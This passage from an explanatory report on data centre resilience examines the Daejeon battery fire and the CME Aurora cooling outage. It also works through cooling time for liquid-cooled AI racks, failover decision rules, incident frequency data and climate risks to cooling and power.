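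The centre estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won ($44 million). The auditors put it at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million at the same exchange rate) because they also counted lost files, civil servants' wasted time and public inconvenience. These indirect costs made up 71% of their total. An operator deciding how much to spend on backups would have seriously underestimated what a fire could cost everyone else.

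A year after the fire, the centre had moved the batteries out of its computer rooms. According to Edaily's *Minister inspects data centre a year after fire* (2026), 97 important Daejeon systems will get disaster recovery in stages until 2028. Choi (2026) reports in *Public information systems to recover within an hour* that the government wants its most important systems to recover within an hour of a disaster and plans to close the Daejeon centre.

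### The cooling failure in Aurora

CME Group, which runs the exchange, sold its data centre in Aurora, about 80 km from Chicago, to CyrusOne in 2016 and rents it back. Before freezing weather in late November 2025, staff and contractors failed to follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). Operators drain towers because standing water can freeze and damage them, but a drained tower can't release heat. CyrusOne has said that the error overloaded the cooling system, but not which step its staff missed.

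CME says the first repair attempts made the problem worse and caused several chillers to fail. Trading in gold, oil, interest rates and many other products stopped on 28 November for more than ten hours. The site never lost power, so its batteries and generators could not help.

de Wet (2025), in *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market*, describes the cooling as N+2, so it had two spare units. But if all the chillers release their heat through the same towers, one mistake with the towers can disable them together. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* classes the Aurora outage as a single-point failure, which is compatible with having spare chillers.

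Both accidents began when people departed from safe procedures during planned work. In a 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 92% of operators said human error had contributed at least slightly to their serious outages. The most common form was staff not following procedures, named by 59% of respondents to a related question.

CyrusOne has since changed its cold-weather procedures, put more engineers on site and added backup cooling. Carrier Management (2025) describes Aurora as an older site with older systems, so newer buildings may be less prone to this failure. The outage also led Goldman Sachs to pause a $1.3 billion bond sale for CyrusOne, and Citigroup pointed out that some data centre leases let tenants leave after cooling failures.

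### How long a liquid-cooled rack has

An AI hall would have much less time for repairs than Aurora did. If nothing removes the heat, the time before a rack's coolant warms by Δ*T* degrees is

*t* = *mc*Δ*T* / *P*,

where *m* is the mass of the water, *c* is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by 1 °C (4,186 joules) and *P* is the rack's power. For a 130 kW rack with 200 litres of water in its loop, a rise of 10 °C takes 200 × 4,186 × 10 / 130,000, or about 64 seconds.

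This assumes the pumps keep the water moving. If they stop too, the chips heat only the small amount of water in their cold plates and overheat sooner. The operator can gain time by reducing the rack's power or adding water.

| Response | Time until the coolant is 10 °C warmer |
|---|---|
| None | 1 minute 4 seconds |
| Cut power by 80% after 30 seconds | 3 minutes 22 seconds |
| Cut power by 80% at once | 5 minutes 22 seconds |
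| Keep full power, with 1,900 litres of water | About 10 minutes |

Cutting the power after 30 seconds leaves just enough time to save a 14 TB checkpoint, which takes a little over two minutes with the fast storage assumed earlier. Software has to cut the power automatically, because nobody can diagnose a chiller fault in half a minute. Adding water is simpler, but the water takes up a lot of space. Ten minutes of reserve cooling for all the computers at Colossus 2 would require about 13.6 million litres, more than five Olympic swimming pools, if the water could warm by only 10 °C.

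### Batteries beside the computers

South Korea moved its batteries away from its computers. Despite the fire risk, some AI developers are moving batteries closer to their computers to smooth the swings in power demand that training causes.

The 10 kW EasyRider prototype has a battery of about 7 kWh. At the same ratio, a 130 kW rack would need about 95 kWh, as much as a large electric car. Five minutes of ordinary UPS backup for that rack takes about 11 kWh. A commercial version might need far less capacity per kilowatt than the prototype, because smoothing uses only a small part of the battery's capacity.

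Operators can reduce the danger with fire barriers and with cells less prone to thermal runaway, such as lithium iron phosphate. Liquid cooling also changes the decision Daejeon's staff faced. Water from a sprinkler can still ruin a rack of AI chips, and at Colossus 2's average cost per chip, a rack of 72 would be worth over $2 million. But staff who hold back water to spare one rack may lose the whole hall.

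### When to switch to the backup site

CME had a backup data centre in the New York area but chose not to move trading there, because it expected a brief outage based on the information it had. Moving an exchange is risky because staff must make sure no order disappears or counts twice, and every trading firm has to reconnect.

The decision to stay may have been reasonable at first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that moving would have stopped trading for three hours, and that CME saw a 90% chance of a repair within one hour and a 10% chance of an 11-hour outage. The expected wait was at most two hours, so staying was better. But if the first hour passed without a repair, ten more hours of waiting remained, and moving at that point would have restored trading after four hours in total instead of 11. An operator therefore needs to reconsider such a decision at a fixed time.

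Operators who don't trust their forecasts can also wait for as long as a move would take, then move if the service is still down. If moving takes three hours, the total outage is at most six hours, and never more than twice as long as it would have been with perfect foresight. This rule matters most when the forecast comes from the people making the repairs, since they may be too optimistic.

An AI service is easier to move to another data centre than an exchange in one respect, because most chatbot requests don't depend on a shared record like an order book. But it still needs unused chips at the other site.

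### Where each response failed

An operator facing a fire or a cooling failure has to detect it, decide what to do, turn off computers to reduce load, switch to another site and restore normal service.

| Step | Daejeon | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Workers were beside the batteries when the fire began | Temperatures rose, but CyrusOne has not said when alarms first sounded |
| Decide | Staff asked firefighters to hold back water | CME waited for a repair |
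| Shed load | Staff did not cut the computer room's power | Not disclosed |
| Fail over | Staff used disaster recovery for 7 of 709 systems | CME left its backup site unused |
| Restore | 95 days, with some files lost permanently | More than 10 hours, after early repairs made the fault worse |

In Daejeon, the most damaging failure was that most systems had nowhere else to run, though using water sooner might have saved part of the room. South Korea needs to spend years building standby systems. CME already had standby equipment and could have shortened its outage by deciding to switch to it.

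### How often fires and power failures happen

In Donnellan and colleagues' surveys, the share of operators with a damaging outage in the previous three years fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025. About one in ten of the latest outages was serious or severe. They also find that major fires have gradually become more frequent, and that lithium-ion batteries are a clear contributing factor. Total fires can rise even as the typical site becomes more reliable, because the number of sites is growing.

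The Energy Incident Register, which collects public reports of data centre fires and power failures, shows a steeper rise. ServerNews' *Data centre fires and power outages have more than doubled since 2024* (2026) gives the register's counts as 8 incidents in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 by about mid-October. The register initially listed 93 incidents since 2010. Reports identified the equipment responsible in only 40 of these, and in 22 of those it was a UPS or a battery room.

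The register's total then jumped to 174, and nearly all the additions were older incidents. Incidents since 2024 were about five times as frequent as in 2010–2023 in the first version, but only twice as frequent in the expanded version. Searching more old news could shrink the increase further, and neither version adjusts for growth in the number of data centres. The register is useful for finding cases but is weak evidence that any given site has become more dangerous.

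None of these figures provides much information about the largest AI sites, most of which opened only recently. Donnellan and colleagues note that the building boom has led some owners who cannot get generators, transformers or UPS units in time to buy second-hand equipment or use unproven suppliers, and that this may have contributed to several failures.

The closest parallel to Daejeon in 2026 was a June fire in a lithium-ion battery room in New Delhi. It badly damaged a data centre belonging to STT Global Data Centres, disrupted some online services and may have destroyed data, according to Uptime Institute's *Mitigating lithium-ion fire risks* (2026). ServerNews links a fire at a Delhi data centre to a week of network problems for Google Cloud's Indian customers. No major AI service is known to have gone down in 2026 because of a battery fire or a cooling failure, but operators rarely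 publish the causes of short outages.

### Heat and flooding

Weather can disable cooling and power together. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 55% of 310 operators included climate risk in their resilience assessments, while 80% included electrical equipment. These figures don't show how many planned sites are exposed to climate risk.

A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has an 18% chance of happening at least once in 20 years, so a building may well experience one in its lifetime. Spare generators on the same low ground would flood together. Raising the electrical equipment or choosing higher ground is much easier before construction than after.

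A site can release less heat in hot weather. Fans that cool water with outside air remove heat roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the water and the air. If water returns from the racks at 55 °C, the difference is 20 degrees on a 35 °C day but 15 degrees on a 40 °C day, so the same fans remove about a quarter less heat. Unless the designers allowed for such a day, the operator would have to run fewer chips or add chillers, which use more power just when the heat lowers the output of gas turbines.
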